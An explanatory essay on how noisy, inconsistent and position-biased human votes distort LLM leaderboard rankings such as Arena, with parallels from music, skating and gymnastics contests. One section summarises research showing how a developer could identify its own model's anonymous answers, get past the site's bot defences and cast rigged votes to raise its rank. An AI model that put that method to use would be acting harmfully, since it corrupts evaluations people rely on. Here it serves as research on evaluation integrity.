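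Both calculations are correct. The 0.8 measures how well the experts agreed on which answer was better, while the 0.5 measures how well they agreed on which battles GPT-4-Turbo lost, after allowing for their shared view that it usually won. For the site's voters and the first expert, the same two calculations give about 0.5 and slightly below 0. They agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was the better model, but they agreed on which battles it had lost no more often than chance would predict.

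Voters need only agree on which model usually wins to rank GPT-4-Turbo above Llama 2 13B. Two models at the top of a leaderboard may be so evenly matched that neither usually wins, and then voters can agree only if they judge individual answers the same way.

### Wavering, different tastes and close answers

Two people can disagree about a pair because at least one of them is wavering, or because they have different tastes. A study can separate these causes if it measures both how often a person repeats their own verdict and how often two people agree, on the same pairs. Call the first rate W and the second B. Then

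1 − B = (1 − W) + (W − B)

The left side is the total disagreement between two people. On the right, 1 − W is how often a person disagrees with themselves, so it is the part that comes from wavering. The rest, W − B, comes from lasting differences between people.

Suppose two people must each pick one answer from the same pair, and each vote is independent. The first votes for the left answer with probability p and the second with probability q. The first person's chance of repeating their vote is p² + (1 − p)², and the second's is q² + (1 − q)². Their chance of agreeing with each other is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting this from the average of the two repeat rates leaves (p − q)², which is zero only if the two people have the same tendency. If the short answer is on the left, Ana, who always votes for the short answer, has p = 1, and Ben, who always votes for the long one, has q = 0, so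 their disagreement comes entirely from different tastes. If two people vote by tossing coins, p = q = 0.5, and their disagreement comes entirely from inconsistency in their own votes.

Zhao and colleagues measured both rates on the same 400 examples. W was 94% and B was 82%, so of the 18 points of disagreement, 6 came from wavering and 12 from lasting differences between experts. In the humanities and social sciences, wavering accounted for 4 points and lasting differences for 18, while in healthcare they accounted for 9 and 4. Each group had only 100 questions, so part of that contrast may be due to chance. Experts who remembered their earlier verdicts would also raise W, which would make wavering look smaller and lasting differences look larger.

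The memory study doesn't allow such a split, because only the person whose life the notes described could judge the answers. The 71.4% for research reports can't be split either, because it includes no repeated judgments by the same expert.

How close the two answers are in quality affects both how much each person wavers and how often two people disagree. When the answers are nearly equal, p is near 0.5 for many people, so they waver, and a small difference in taste can lead two people to choose differently. Fan and colleagues had an AI judge score each slide out of 100 and compared its scores with the choices of people who hadn't declared a tie. When the scores were less than 2 points apart, people chose the slide the AI judge had scored higher 47% of the time. This rose to 58% for gaps of 2 to 5 points, 70% for gaps of 5 to 10 and 87% for larger ones. These figures compare people with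 an AI judge, but two people probably also agree more often when one answer is clearly better.

A voter who changes their vote on the same pair may be careless, or may be attentive and facing two equally good answers. Testing voters on easy pairs can distinguish the two, because a careless voter will be inconsistent on those too. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people how similar two answers were, and included some pairs of identical answers. People gave these the top similarity score in 46 of 48 cases, so they were paying attention.

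The same study repeated some pairs after a long delay with the order of the answers reversed. Voting studies also need to reverse the order, because otherwise someone who always votes for the left answer would look perfectly consistent.

| Study design | What it can measure |
|---|---|
| One person judges each pair twice | Wavering |
| Several people judge each pair once | Total disagreement |
| Several people judge each pair twice | Wavering and lasting differences, separately |
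| As above, with some identical and some very unequal pairs | Whether people waver from carelessness or because the answers are close |

Even the most complete of these designs can't show whether people understood the question the same way. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can still repeat all of their own verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeats can't reveal this kind of difference, so it ends up in W − B along with real differences in taste. To detect it, researchers would have to ask people how they understood the question.

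In an experiment reported in *DMoERM*, annotators agreed more often on which text was better when they first scored each one on five qualities, such as readability and richness of content. Without that step, some of their disagreement probably came from focusing on different qualities.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes how researchers find unreliable annotators by giving each person some items twice and comparing only that person's two labels for each item. Hodgson used a similar method with wine judges.

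### Why live votes reveal so little about consistency

Arena's ordinary battles contain almost no repeats, since people normally vote once on the answers to their own prompts. In the early data of Chiang and colleagues, the average user had cast fewer than three votes. A person who typed the same prompt again would seldom get the same two models. With 50 models there are 1,225 possible pairs, so if all were equally likely, the chance of drawing the same pair would be less than one in a thousand. Even then, the models would probably word their answers differently. The site would also have revealed their names after the first vote, so a voter who recognised the answers would no longer be judging blind.

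A stable leaderboard doesn't show that people vote consistently, because averages can be stable even when single votes aren't. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared ways of placing advertisements in AI answers. The researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each half. Reliability between the halves was 0.975 when the advertisements were labeled and 0.966 when they weren't. Each half pooled many judgments, so individual inconsistency had mostly averaged out.

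For the copied slides, two people agreed on only 59.1% of pairs, but the scores Fan and colleagues calculated from all the human votes correlated at 0.96 with the AI judge's average scores for the ten systems.

To measure its voters' retest reliability, Arena would have to store some battles and show them again to the same voters when they return, with the sides swapped and the model names still hidden. If people repeat about 80% of their verdicts, Arena would need only about 1,500 repeated battles, each from a different voter, to estimate that rate to within two percentage points.

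## What random and careless votes do to model scores

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people who judged the same pairs of answers again after three days preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If random slips explain all the mismatches, about one vote in five went against the person's real preference. Slips at that rate would make the gaps between models look much smaller than they are, but would not, on average, change the order of the models unless slips are more common in some battles than in others or some pairs of models meet more often.

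### From repeated verdicts to a flip rate

Suppose a voter has a stable preference for one of two answers, and each vote has the same chance ε of going the other way, whatever the voter did before. This chance is the flip rate. Two votes on the same pair match if both follow the preference, with probability (1 − ε)², or if both are flips, with probability ε². So

P(same vote twice) = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

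If this equals 0.68, then ε(1 − ε) is 0.16, and ε is either 0.2 or 0.8. A flip rate of 0.8 would mean that people usually vote against their own preference, so 0.2 is the plausible value.

| Repeated verdicts | Same both times | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Memory study, slight preferences | 58.6% | 0.29 |
| Memory study, all preferences | 68.0% | 0.20 |
| Memory study, strong preferences | 73.9% | 0.15 |
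| Experts on scientific literature | 94% | 0.03 |

The flip rate of 0.20 is a rough estimate. The 68% has a confidence interval of 57% to 77%, which corresponds to flip rates from 0.31 down to 0.13. If we leave out the 13 or 14 mismatches that were probably second verdicts of "about the same", people repeated about 83% of their decisive verdicts, which gives a flip rate of 0.09.

The formula also assumes that preferences don't change between the two votes. Psychologists who study choices between gambles use a "true and error" model that allows for such changes. *TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) explains that in this model, answers vary because people differ, change their minds, and make random errors. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed within one block of questions but may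 change before the next. Three days is long enough for some people to change their minds. If 10% of the preferences in the memory study had reversed, the flip rate would be about 0.16 instead of 0.20. To separate changes of mind from random errors, a study would have to show people each pair twice in one session, with other pairs in between, and again in a later session.

Errors must also be independent. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* lists lapses of attention, misreading and pressing the wrong button as sources of error. A judge who presses the wrong button is unlikely to do so again on the same pair a week later, but one who misreads a sentence may misread it the same way twice, and a retest would count that error as consistency.

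Finally, the formula assumes the same flip rate for every pair. Suppose people vote at random on 64% of pairs and never make a mistake on the rest. They would still repeat 68% of their votes (36% plus half of 64%), but the average flip rate would be 0.32, because half of the random votes go against their preference. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs with the same repeat rate gives an average between 0.20 and 0.32. The conversion used earlier for wine judges, which allows for a realistic spread of easy and hard pairs, gives 0.24.

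### How flips shrink a lead

Let p be the share of battles in which the voter's stable preference is for model A over model B. A wins the vote if the voter prefers A and doesn't flip, or prefers B and does. Its recorded win rate is therefore

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides shows that flips multiply A's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 0.20, that factor is 0.6, so a 60:40 preference appears as 56:44. The corresponding score gap shrinks from 70 points to 42.

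| Score gap without flips | Recorded gap at a flip rate of 0.20 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 |
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 59 |
| 200 | 112 |
| 400 | 187 |

Large gaps shrink proportionally more than small ones. Even if voters always preferred A, it would win only 80% of the votes, so no two models that meet directly could appear more than 241 points apart.

A smaller lead takes more votes to detect. The 95% confidence interval around a win rate of 60% excludes 50% after about 92 decisive votes, but the interval around 56% needs about 263. For small leads, a flip rate of ε multiplies the number of votes needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², or about 2.8 when ε is 0.20. *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings* (Xu, Sun and Cheng, 2024) finds the same factor for platforms that deliberately flip some answers to protect people's privacy. It proves that even a method that knows the flip rate and corrects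 for it can't avoid a loss of precision of this order.

Flipped votes hardly change the width of a score's confidence interval, because a vote between two evenly matched models is already close to a coin toss. After 10,000 votes, the interval extends about 7 points to each side whether voters are careful or careless. Readers therefore can't infer the flip rate from a narrow interval.

The psychologist Charles Spearman published a similar result for correlations in 1904. Random error in two measurements multiplies their correlation by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the measurements' reliabilities. A measurement's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. The formula can be applied to votes by counting a vote for the left answer as +1 and a vote for the right answer as −1. If the site assigns sides at random, two votes by the same person on the same pair have a correlation of (1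 − 2ε)², which is 0.36 at a flip rate ε of 0.20. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6, the same factor by which a model's lead shrinks.

Noise can therefore make votes look less valid than the preferences behind them. If people's preferences correlated at 0.5 with a perfect measure of accuracy, their recorded votes would correlate at only 0.3.

### When noise keeps the order

Suppose every pair of models meets equally often and the flip rate ε is the same for every pair. Flips then change a model's average win rate from w to ε + (1 − 2ε)w. If ε is below 1/2, this value rises with w, so the models keep their order by average win rate.

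It remains to show that the Bradley-Terry fit puts models in that order too. The fit makes each model's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. Give every model an imaginary battle against itself, worth half a win. The expected total for a model of strength θ, counting one battle per opponent, is then

S(θ) = Σₖ 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − θₖ)))

where the sum runs over all the models. Because of the imaginary battles, S is the same function for every model, and it rises with θ. A model with more wins therefore has a higher strength, and equal noise leaves the order unchanged in expectation. In any finite set of votes, two models can still swap places by chance, and they do so more easily when noise has narrowed the gap between them.

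Flipped votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but this argument doesn't need them to. Xu and colleagues give an example in which A beats B by odds of 2 to 1, B beats C by 2 to 1, and A beats C by 4 to 1. With a flip rate of one third, the first two win rates become 55.6% and the third becomes 60%, whereas the formula would predict 61% for the third from the first two. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove more generally that, with equal pairing, the fit ranks competitors by average win rate even when the formula is wrong. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) skips the formula and ranks competitors by counting their wins.

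The order of the models can stay the same even if some voters are more careless than others. If the careless voters have the same preferences as the rest and judge the same mix of models, the site behaves like one where every voter has the average flip rate.

Equal pairing matters more, because flipped votes can reverse the order of two models that face different opponents. Suppose that without flips a weak model W scores 1,000, A scores 1,200, B scores 1,210 and a strong model S scores 1,400. A meets only W, B meets only S, and S and W also meet each other. With a flip rate of 0.20 in every battle, A appears 112 points above W, S appears 187 above W, and B appears 107 below S. If W stays at 1,000, A gets 1,112 and B gets 1,080. B should be 10 points ahead of A but is 32 behind, because the large gap between S and W has shrunk the most.

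Arena's pairs are much less lopsided than this, and it weights votes to offset the uneven choice of pairs. But Tang and colleagues show that uneven pairing can put competitors in the wrong order however many games they play, even when a stronger competitor does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. They also tested about 1.5 million Arena battles between 129 models and rejected the hypothesis that the votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Flipped votes could be one of many reasons for the mismatch. The mismatch seems small, since a method that estimated each pair's win rate separately predicted the votes slightly worse than Elo ratings did.

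### When noise reverses the order

If voters make more mistakes in some battles than in others, the order can change even with equal pairing. In the invented example below, A is the best of three models. In the last column, voters flip 20% of their votes between A and C, perhaps because those two write in similar styles, and make no mistakes in other battles.

| Win rate | No flips | 20% flips in all battles | 20% flips only between A and C |
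|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 52% | 51.2% | 52% |
| A against C | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| B against C | 76% | 65.6% | 76% |
| A's average | 66% | 59.6% | 60% |
| B's average | 62% | 57.2% | 62% |
| C's average | 22% | 33.2% | 28% |

Equal noise across all pairs brings the averages closer together but leaves A first. If only the battles between A and C are noisy, B takes first place even though A still beats B head to head, because A loses votes it should have won against C and B's votes are unaffected. Collecting more votes would only make the wrong order look more certain.

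Noise that varies with the prompt can do the same. Suppose half of all prompts are about coding and half are casual chat. Voters prefer A's answer to B's on 70% of the coding prompts and 40% of the chat prompts, so A should win 55% of its battles against B. If voters find code hard to check and flip 40% of their coding votes, A's win rate falls to 54% on coding and 47% overall. This puts B ahead, because the noise has reduced the influence of the coding prompts. The arithmetic is the same when two groups of voters have different tastes and one group votes more carelessly.

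The harm done by a given number of mistakes depends on which pairs they affect. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges who all agreed with human verdicts exactly 60% of the time. Judges who made most of their mistakes on very unequal pairs produced much worse rankings than judges who spread them evenly. A flipped verdict between equal competitors is as likely to help one as the other, but when the pair is unequal, it usually takes a win from the stronger competitor.

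Brocai and Becker then had six AI models judge pairs of school texts and pairs of student essays, with each pair shown in both orders, and compared the resulting rankings with human ratings. A judge's consistency on the most unequal pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of its ranking, while its consistency on the closest pairs correlated at only 0.25. There were just 12 combinations of judge and text collection, so the 0.25 is very uncertain, but the 0.90 is unlikely to be due to chance.

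People in the memory study also seemed to waver more when their preference was slight, which is the less harmful pattern. This is only partly reassuring for a leaderboard because, as Brocai and Becker acknowledge, close pairs matter more when competitors are nearly equal, and the top models are.

### Random, malicious and arbitrary votes on Arena

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested how bad votes would affect a real leaderboard. They took 55,000 votes that Arena had released, covering 64 models, and treated the ranking from those votes as correct. They then replaced some of the votes and recalculated the ranks of three models.

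In the first test, they replaced votes with random ones, as if apathetic visitors had clicked without reading. In the second, they replaced votes with ones for the model whose rank they were measuring, as if its developer were cheating. These are the ranks when 10% of the votes were bad:

| Model | Original rank | With random votes | With votes for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
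| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

Random votes moved one model up five places, another down five, and left the third where it was. Replacing 10% of votes with random ones adds fairly mild noise. A random vote matches the original about half the time, so the effect is like a flip rate of 0.05, which shrinks small score gaps by a tenth and doesn't systematically favour any model.

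The five-place moves look like chance in a small dataset. With 55,000 votes and 64 models, the average model has about 1,700 votes. Replacing a tenth of those at random would typically move its score by about 4 points, enough to shift it several places where neighbouring models are a point or two apart. For a model with 50,000 votes, the typical move would be less than one point. The pattern across noise levels also suggests chance, since Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%. Zhao, Rush and Goyal report only one rank for each setting, so the spread between different random draws is unknown. They assumed the 10% figure because nobody had measured how many of Arena's voters are apathetic.

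Malicious votes moved all three models up, by 4, 7 and 11 places. (The paper prints the largest move as a gain of 9, which doesn't match the ranks it gives.) These votes consistently favor one model, so they don't average out. If a model wins half of its battles and a cheat then casts 10% of the votes in them, always for that model, its win rate rises to 55% and its score by about 35 points. The gain is the same after a thousand votes or a million if the cheat's share stays the same.

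To cheat, someone must recognise the model from its unnamed answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal wrote a program that checks how probable each word of an answer would be if the target model had written it. A developer can run this check for its own model. The program recognised 91% to 100% of the target's answers and correctly rejected 87% to 90% of the others. In October 2024 the team also sent 100 automated prompts to the live site and got past its bot defences. They voted "tie" each time to avoid distorting the ranking. A fifth of the answers came from two models released two days later, so a developer may find it easy to collect a large share of a new model's votes.

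Zhao, Rush and Goyal use "arbitrary" for their third kind of vote, cast by people who try their best on questions with no right answer, such as how to improve the education system. Four computer science students rated answers to such questions on five qualities, including reasoning and writing style, and agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa between −0.12 and 0.27. The team did not simulate how these votes affect ranks, and argued that they are not noise. If two models please equally many people, a split vote is the correct result. The students' low agreement could come from different tastes or from individual students being inconsistent.

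Careless votes can also favour certain models without any intent to cheat. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either one will consistently favour wordy models. The flip-rate formula doesn't describe such a voter, because it assumes that errors are random.

### When a voter has no preference to flip

Some voters may change their vote because two answers seem equally good to them, though the analysis above treats a changed vote as a mistake. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, researchers adjusted choices between gambles until people were nearly indifferent, then repeated one of the last choices. People chose the same option 70.8% of the time. According to the study, reversal rates of up to a third are common in such experiments.

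The overall repeat rate in a retest can't distinguish undecided voters from error-prone ones. Suppose some voters have no preference in 64% of battles, where they toss a coin, and vote without error in the rest. They would repeat 68% of their votes, just like voters who always have a preference but vote against it 20% of the time. If the error-prone voters produced a recorded win rate of 56:44, their true preference would be 60:40. The same result from the undecided voters would need no correction if having no preference counts as half a win for each model, as a tie does on Arena.

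The memory study probably contains some of both. Its participants picked a side in all 75 of the first verdicts, although they could have chosen "about the same", so few can have been completely undecided at the time. But those who called an answer only slightly better may have been close to indifferent.

Undecided voters add less noise to model scores if they have a tie button. Tossing a coin gives each model half a win on average, but it adds random variation that a recorded tie does not. In the example above, it would take about 263 votes to establish the 56:44 lead if the undecided voters tossed coins, but only about 92 if they all declared ties. In the ordinary chats that Arena turns into battles, undecided voters can skip but cannot declare a tie. Skipping avoids the coin toss but leaves no record that the two answers seemed equally good.

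## Order effects in judged competitions and in paired votes

Judges also make systematic errors. In most of the music contests studied, entrants drawn to perform late did better than those drawn to perform early, although the draw had nothing to do with talent. The closest equivalent on a leaderboard is side bias, a tendency to prefer the answer on one side of the screen. Each model takes part in thousands of battles, rather than getting one draw as a singer does, so a site can remove nearly all of the bias's effect on model scores by choosing the sides at random.

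### Position, contrast and drift

A serial position effect is a change in an entrant's marks caused by when they appear in a sequence. If a singer would get 7 out of 10 when singing second and 8 when singing last, regardless of who sang before them, the extra point is a serial position effect.

In a contrast effect, judges compare an entrant with the previous one, so a decent singer might get a 6 right after a brilliant singer but an 8 right after a poor one. The opposite could also happen, if a strong performance makes the judges more generous to the next entrant.

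Drift is a gradual change in a judge's standards over months or years. A judge who averages 7 in their first season and 8 in their tenth has drifted, but entrants within one season all face much the same standard. A serial position effect, by contrast, starts again with every contest.

To measure any effect of position, researchers need contests where the running order is drawn by lot. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) report in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* that gymnastics coaches put their best team member last, so late performers would score higher even if the judges were perfect.

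### Late performers in music and figure skating

At the Queen Elisabeth competition for classical musicians in Brussels, twelve finalists play on six consecutive nights, two per night, in an order drawn by lot. In *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996) found that those who appeared first were less likely to reach the top ranks, while those who played on the fifth day were more likely to. The effect was clearest for pianists. Glejser and Heyndels (2001) found that finalists did better later in the week, and that the second finalist of a night did better than the first.

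The draw for performance order may affect a pianist's whole career. Pianists with high scores go on to greater success, which could be because the score itself helps them or because they are better pianists. In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003) used data from eleven competitions to separate these explanations. They relied on the draw because a lucky one raises a pianist's score without making them play better, and they found strong support for the view that the score itself helps.

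Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra (2005), in *Expert Judgment Versus Public Opinion*, analysed 758 songs from the 41 Eurovision Song Contests between 1957 and 1997, when national juries decided the result. After allowing for the country, the host's advantage and the type of act, they found that in a contest with 20 songs, the last song finished about 2.3 places higher on average than a song near the beginning. The opening song, however, did as well as the last.

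Haan and colleagues also compared 44 national finals judged by experts with 26 decided by viewers' phone calls. Singing order influenced viewers more than experts. One possible reason is that experts often hear the songs in advance, so the team looked at 17 other finals in which the public had already heard the songs in semi-finals. The advantage of singing late was at least as large in those finals.

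Eurovision published separate jury and viewer results from 2009. *Order effects in the results of song contests* (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya, 2017) uses them to compare how juries and viewers judged the same songs. It also covers New Wave, a contest for young pop singers in which 10 to 15 expert judges hold up their marks straight after each performance. The table shows the average advantage of performing last instead of first, as a share of the field. For Eurovision between 1957 and 1997, it leaves out the opening song's bonus.

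| Contest and judges | Performances | Advantage of going last |
|---|---|---|
| National finals, viewers, 1988–2001 | 256 | 25% |
| Eurovision, viewers, 2009–2012 | 101 | 21% |
| New Wave, experts, 2005–2016 | 576 | 19% |
| Eurovision, juries, 2009–2012 | 101 | 14% |
| Eurovision, juries, 1957–1997 | 758 | 12% |
| National finals, experts, 1993–2001 | 492 | 6% |

At New Wave, 19% of the field is about three places among 16 singers. That could be enough to lose someone a prize, but the running order explained only 3.5% of the variation in ranks. The estimate is also partly due to 2013, when the correlation between running order and rank was suspiciously strong. Without that year, the correlation falls from 0.19 to 0.15.

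The jury result for 2009–2012 is not statistically significant by the usual standard. But it is about as large as the older jury result, so 101 songs are probably too few to detect an effect of this size. They are also too few to show whether juries resist the effect better than viewers. Haan and colleagues had more data on that question, but their experts and viewers judged different contests.

*Save the last dance for me* (Bruine de Bruin, 2005) also found that later performers received steadily higher marks at the World and European figure skating championships. Marks rose in the same way at Eurovision, whether juries marked each song immediately or waited until the end. Bruine de Bruin confirmed the skating result in 2006 with a larger dataset. A late slot in the first round of a skating competition can also help a skater in the second, because skaters with better first-round scores perform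 later in the second round.

Late performers may also actually perform better. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya point out that contestants can watch those who go before them, which may motivate them to try harder. Contest results alone can't separate this from a bias in the judges.

### Gymnastics and baking

The evidence from gymnastics is mixed. *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics* (Rotthoff, 2015) found a position effect, with scores rising as the competition went on, but no contrast effect, since a gymnast's score did not depend on how the previous gymnast had done. An earlier study of the 2004 Olympics had found that gymnasts scored higher after a strong routine. The order there was not random, however, so the result may reflect gymnasts of similar ability performing one after another rather than a bias in judging.

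Even the rise in scores disappeared in a later dataset. *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* (Rotthoff, 2020) analysed 1,239 routines from the 2013 World Championships. Gymnasts who performed later at first seemed to have an advantage in their execution scores, which measure how well they perform a routine, but the advantage was no longer significant after accounting for the difficulty of the routines. Gymnasts plan their routines in advance, so the most likely explanation is that those with harder routines tended to perform later.

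In *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021) argue that coaches could still influence the order in the qualifying rounds that Rotthoff used. They therefore used only individual apparatus finals, where eight gymnasts usually compete in an order drawn by lot. Their data cover 1,434 routines at 18 championships between 2009 and 2017.

Women's execution scores rose by 0.044 standard deviations for each place later in the performance order, or about 0.3 from first to eighth. On the floor exercise in 2017, performing three or four places later was worth roughly a tenth of the average gap between gold and bronze. Men's scores rose by only 0.006 standard deviations per place, which is indistinguishable from zero. As in Rotthoff's data, the previous gymnast's score made no difference.

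Joustra and colleagues suggest that women's scores leave more room for bias because they include artistry, such as how well a floor routine fits its music. Women might also make better use of knowing what score they need. But the difference between the estimates for men and women is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, studied the technical challenge on *The Great British Bake Off*, a television contest in which expert judges taste dishes without knowing who made them. The judges favoured the first dish and showed no preference for the last, as did judges in other English-language versions of the show. All the contestants finish baking before the tasting begins, so nobody can respond to a rival's result. The judges' appetite might be part of the reason for the preference, in which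 case the effect would be weak evidence about singing or skating.

In an experiment, researchers can choose the order, but they still need to give different orders to different judges. In *Serial Position Effect in Group Decision-Making*, Bindas, Kontek and colleagues (2025) asked three groups of 11 to 19 students to rank eight landscape pictures twice, with the pictures shown in a different order the second time. They concluded that order affected the group's result under some voting rules. But all the students saw the same new order, so some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, like a wine judge's different scores for the same bottle.

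### Why the order might matter

A judge who gives the first singer a 10 has no higher mark for a better singer later. With 20 singers in random order, the first has a one-in-20 chance of being the best, so holding back is sensible. Unkelbach and Memmert propose that judges save extreme marks until they know the range of performances, because they want their marks to be consistent. This would hurt good entrants who go early and help bad entrants who go early.

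They describe an experiment that tested this with a single gymnastics routine. Judges who expected to see only that routine called it "good" or "bad" 57% of the time, and "average" otherwise. Judges who expected to see eight routines called it "good" or "bad" 25% of the time. Neither group had seen any other routines, so earlier performances can't explain the difference. The percentages are consistent with groups of only about 20 judges, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

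In two other experiments, 85 students and 16 professors graded videos of oral exams. Good performances got an A 11.5% of the time when graded fifth, but never when graded first. Poor performances got an F 30.6% of the time when graded fifth and 22.4% when graded first. So going early hurt only the good performances. Most finalists in a prestigious contest are good, which could explain why late performers do better on average.

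Another explanation, based on a theory by the psychologist Amos Tversky, is that people who compare a new performance with an earlier one give more weight to the features of the new one. This favours the later singer if each singer's distinctive features are mostly good, and the earlier singer if they are mostly faults.

Memory probably matters less. People tend to remember the first and last items of a series best, which fits the success of Eurovision's opening songs. But Haan and colleagues point out that remembering a song well is no reason to like it. Marks also rose with position when juries scored each song immediately after it was performed and so had little to remember.

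Drift seems to have a different cause, the judges' growing experience. Kieran O'Connor and Amar Cheema analysed 5,511 scores that the same three judges gave over 20 seasons of a television dance contest (University of Virginia, *From Amazon to ‘Dancing with the Stars,’ Judges’ Ratings Rise Over Time*). Each judge's average rose from season to season, even after the researchers allowed for the quality and experience of the professional dancers. Guest judges, who lacked the regular judges' long experience, did not give higher marks in later seasons.

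O'Connor and Cheema also found rising marks in 1,854 university courses and among 865 prolific Amazon reviewers. In a controlled test, people rated randomly chosen stories and photographs every day for two weeks. Their ratings rose over that time, and they said rating was getting easier but denied becoming more generous. The researchers think people mistake the growing ease of judging for better quality in what they judge.

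Most of these explanations involve marks on a scale, which Arena voters don't give. But voters do compare two answers, and probably read one before the other. Under Tversky's theory, they would favour the answer they read second if both are good, while the Bake Off result suggests they would favour the first. The competition results therefore don't show which side of the screen voters will prefer.

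### One draw or thousands of battles

Bruine de Bruin points out that drawing the order by lot gives every skater the same chance of a good place in the order but does not reduce the serial position effect. After the draw, some skaters have an advantage that stays in the final result.

Contests can reduce order effects if different judges can see the entrants in different orders. Eurovision's juries vote on a dress rehearsal, and Antipov and Pokryshevskaya suggest reversing the running order there. Songs that viewers hear early would then come late for the juries. Since 2013, the producers have chosen the running order to make a better show, instead of leaving it to chance.

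A leaderboard can draw the sides again for every battle. Suppose that appearing on the favoured side adds b to the logarithm of a model's odds of winning, and that appearing on the other side subtracts b. If d is the difference between the strengths of two models A and B, and A appears on each side half the time, its recorded win rate is

½ × [1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b))) + 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − b)))]

If d = 0.4, A wins 59.9% of its battles without side bias. With a bias of b = 0.2, A wins 64.6% on the favoured side and 55.0% on the other. The average is 59.8%, so the bias lowers A's win rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, or 0.7 points on the leaderboard's scale. If A always appeared on the favoured side, its lead over B would grow from 69 points to 104.

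| Side bias b | Favoured side's win rate between equal models | A's recorded win rate with random sides | A's recorded lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 59.9% | 69 points |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 59.8% | 69 points |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 59.3% | 65 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 57.8% | 55 points |
| 2 | 88.1% | 54.2% | 30 points |

When answers are placed on the left or right at random, a side bias that is the same in every battle acts like randomly flipped votes. It shrinks the gaps between models but keeps their expected order if all pairs meet equally often. In the extreme case, a voter always clicks on the left answer, which helps every model equally, just as voting by coin toss would. Including a term for side bias when fitting the ratings can undo some of the shrinkage.

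The sides won't split exactly evenly, but the imbalance is small. In 1,000 battles, model A would typically appear on the favoured side between 48.4% and 51.6% of the time. With a side bias of 0.2, that imbalance changes A's win rate by about 0.15 percentage points, whereas chance variation in the votes typically changes it by 1.5 points. The confidence interval already covers both, because when sides are assigned at random, each vote is a random draw in which A's chance of winning is its overall win rate.

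### How strongly people favour one side

The preference for the left answer in Arena's converted chats shows that people can have a side bias, though it may differ between interfaces. Its effect also depends on how the site assigns sides. If the site usually put the model someone was already chatting with on the left, for example, popular chat models would benefit.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared people's choices between two answers with those of three AI models. People chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. All three AI judges favoured the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time, which corresponds to a side bias of at least 0.4 in the formula above.

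However, the 50% figure may not reflect people's side bias. If the researchers shuffled the answers after people had voted, the shuffle alone would produce a figure close to 50%, even if every voter had preferred the left side. The AI judges' preference for the second answer is more informative because they saw the answers in the shuffled order.

The controls can also make one choice easier than another. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that shows programmers two pieces of code, one above the other. They accept the top one with tab and the bottom one with shift and tab together. A programmer in a hurry might choose the top one just because it takes a single key, so the tool randomizes the order.

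### What random sides leave in place

Randomising sides cannot remove an advantage that a model has on both sides of the screen. A fast model usually finishes its answer first, and some people may vote before the slower answer is complete. If finishing first added 0.1 to the log-odds of winning, the first to finish would win 52.5% of battles between otherwise equal models. A model that finished first in 90% of its battles would then gain about 14 points on average.

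*Copilot Arena* waits for both pieces of code before showing either, since programmers are less likely to accept suggestions that take longer. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* displays both answers as the models write them, in tandem. If this only means they start together, a shorter answer can still finish first. Some users may want a faster model, but a leaderboard meant to measure answer quality shouldn't reward speed.

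Earlier battles can also affect later ones. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a version of Arena in which a person could ask a follow-up question after voting, and two new models would answer it. One session contained 118 votes. Both new models received the winning answer from the previous battle as part of the conversation. After a tie, each received the earlier answer from its own side.

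LMArena found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better when the earlier answers came only from models in their own family. This resembles the effect of the previous entrant in a contest, except that the earlier answer can change what the next model writes as well as how the voter judges it. Randomizing the sides on which models appear doesn't remove this effect if both models continue from the same answer. A developer with several strong models might gain a little, because its answers would win more often and so appear more often in later conversations.

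Changes in voters' standards are another problem. If voters come to expect more from every model, they will still prefer the same answer in each pair, but they may press "both are bad" more often, which counts as a tie. Suppose voters who choose an answer prefer A to B 60% of the time. If 10% of votes are ties and each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 59% and its rating lead is 63 points. If stricter voters raise the share of ties to 30%, A's win rate falls to 57% and its lead to 49 points, even though no voter has changed their mind about which model is better.

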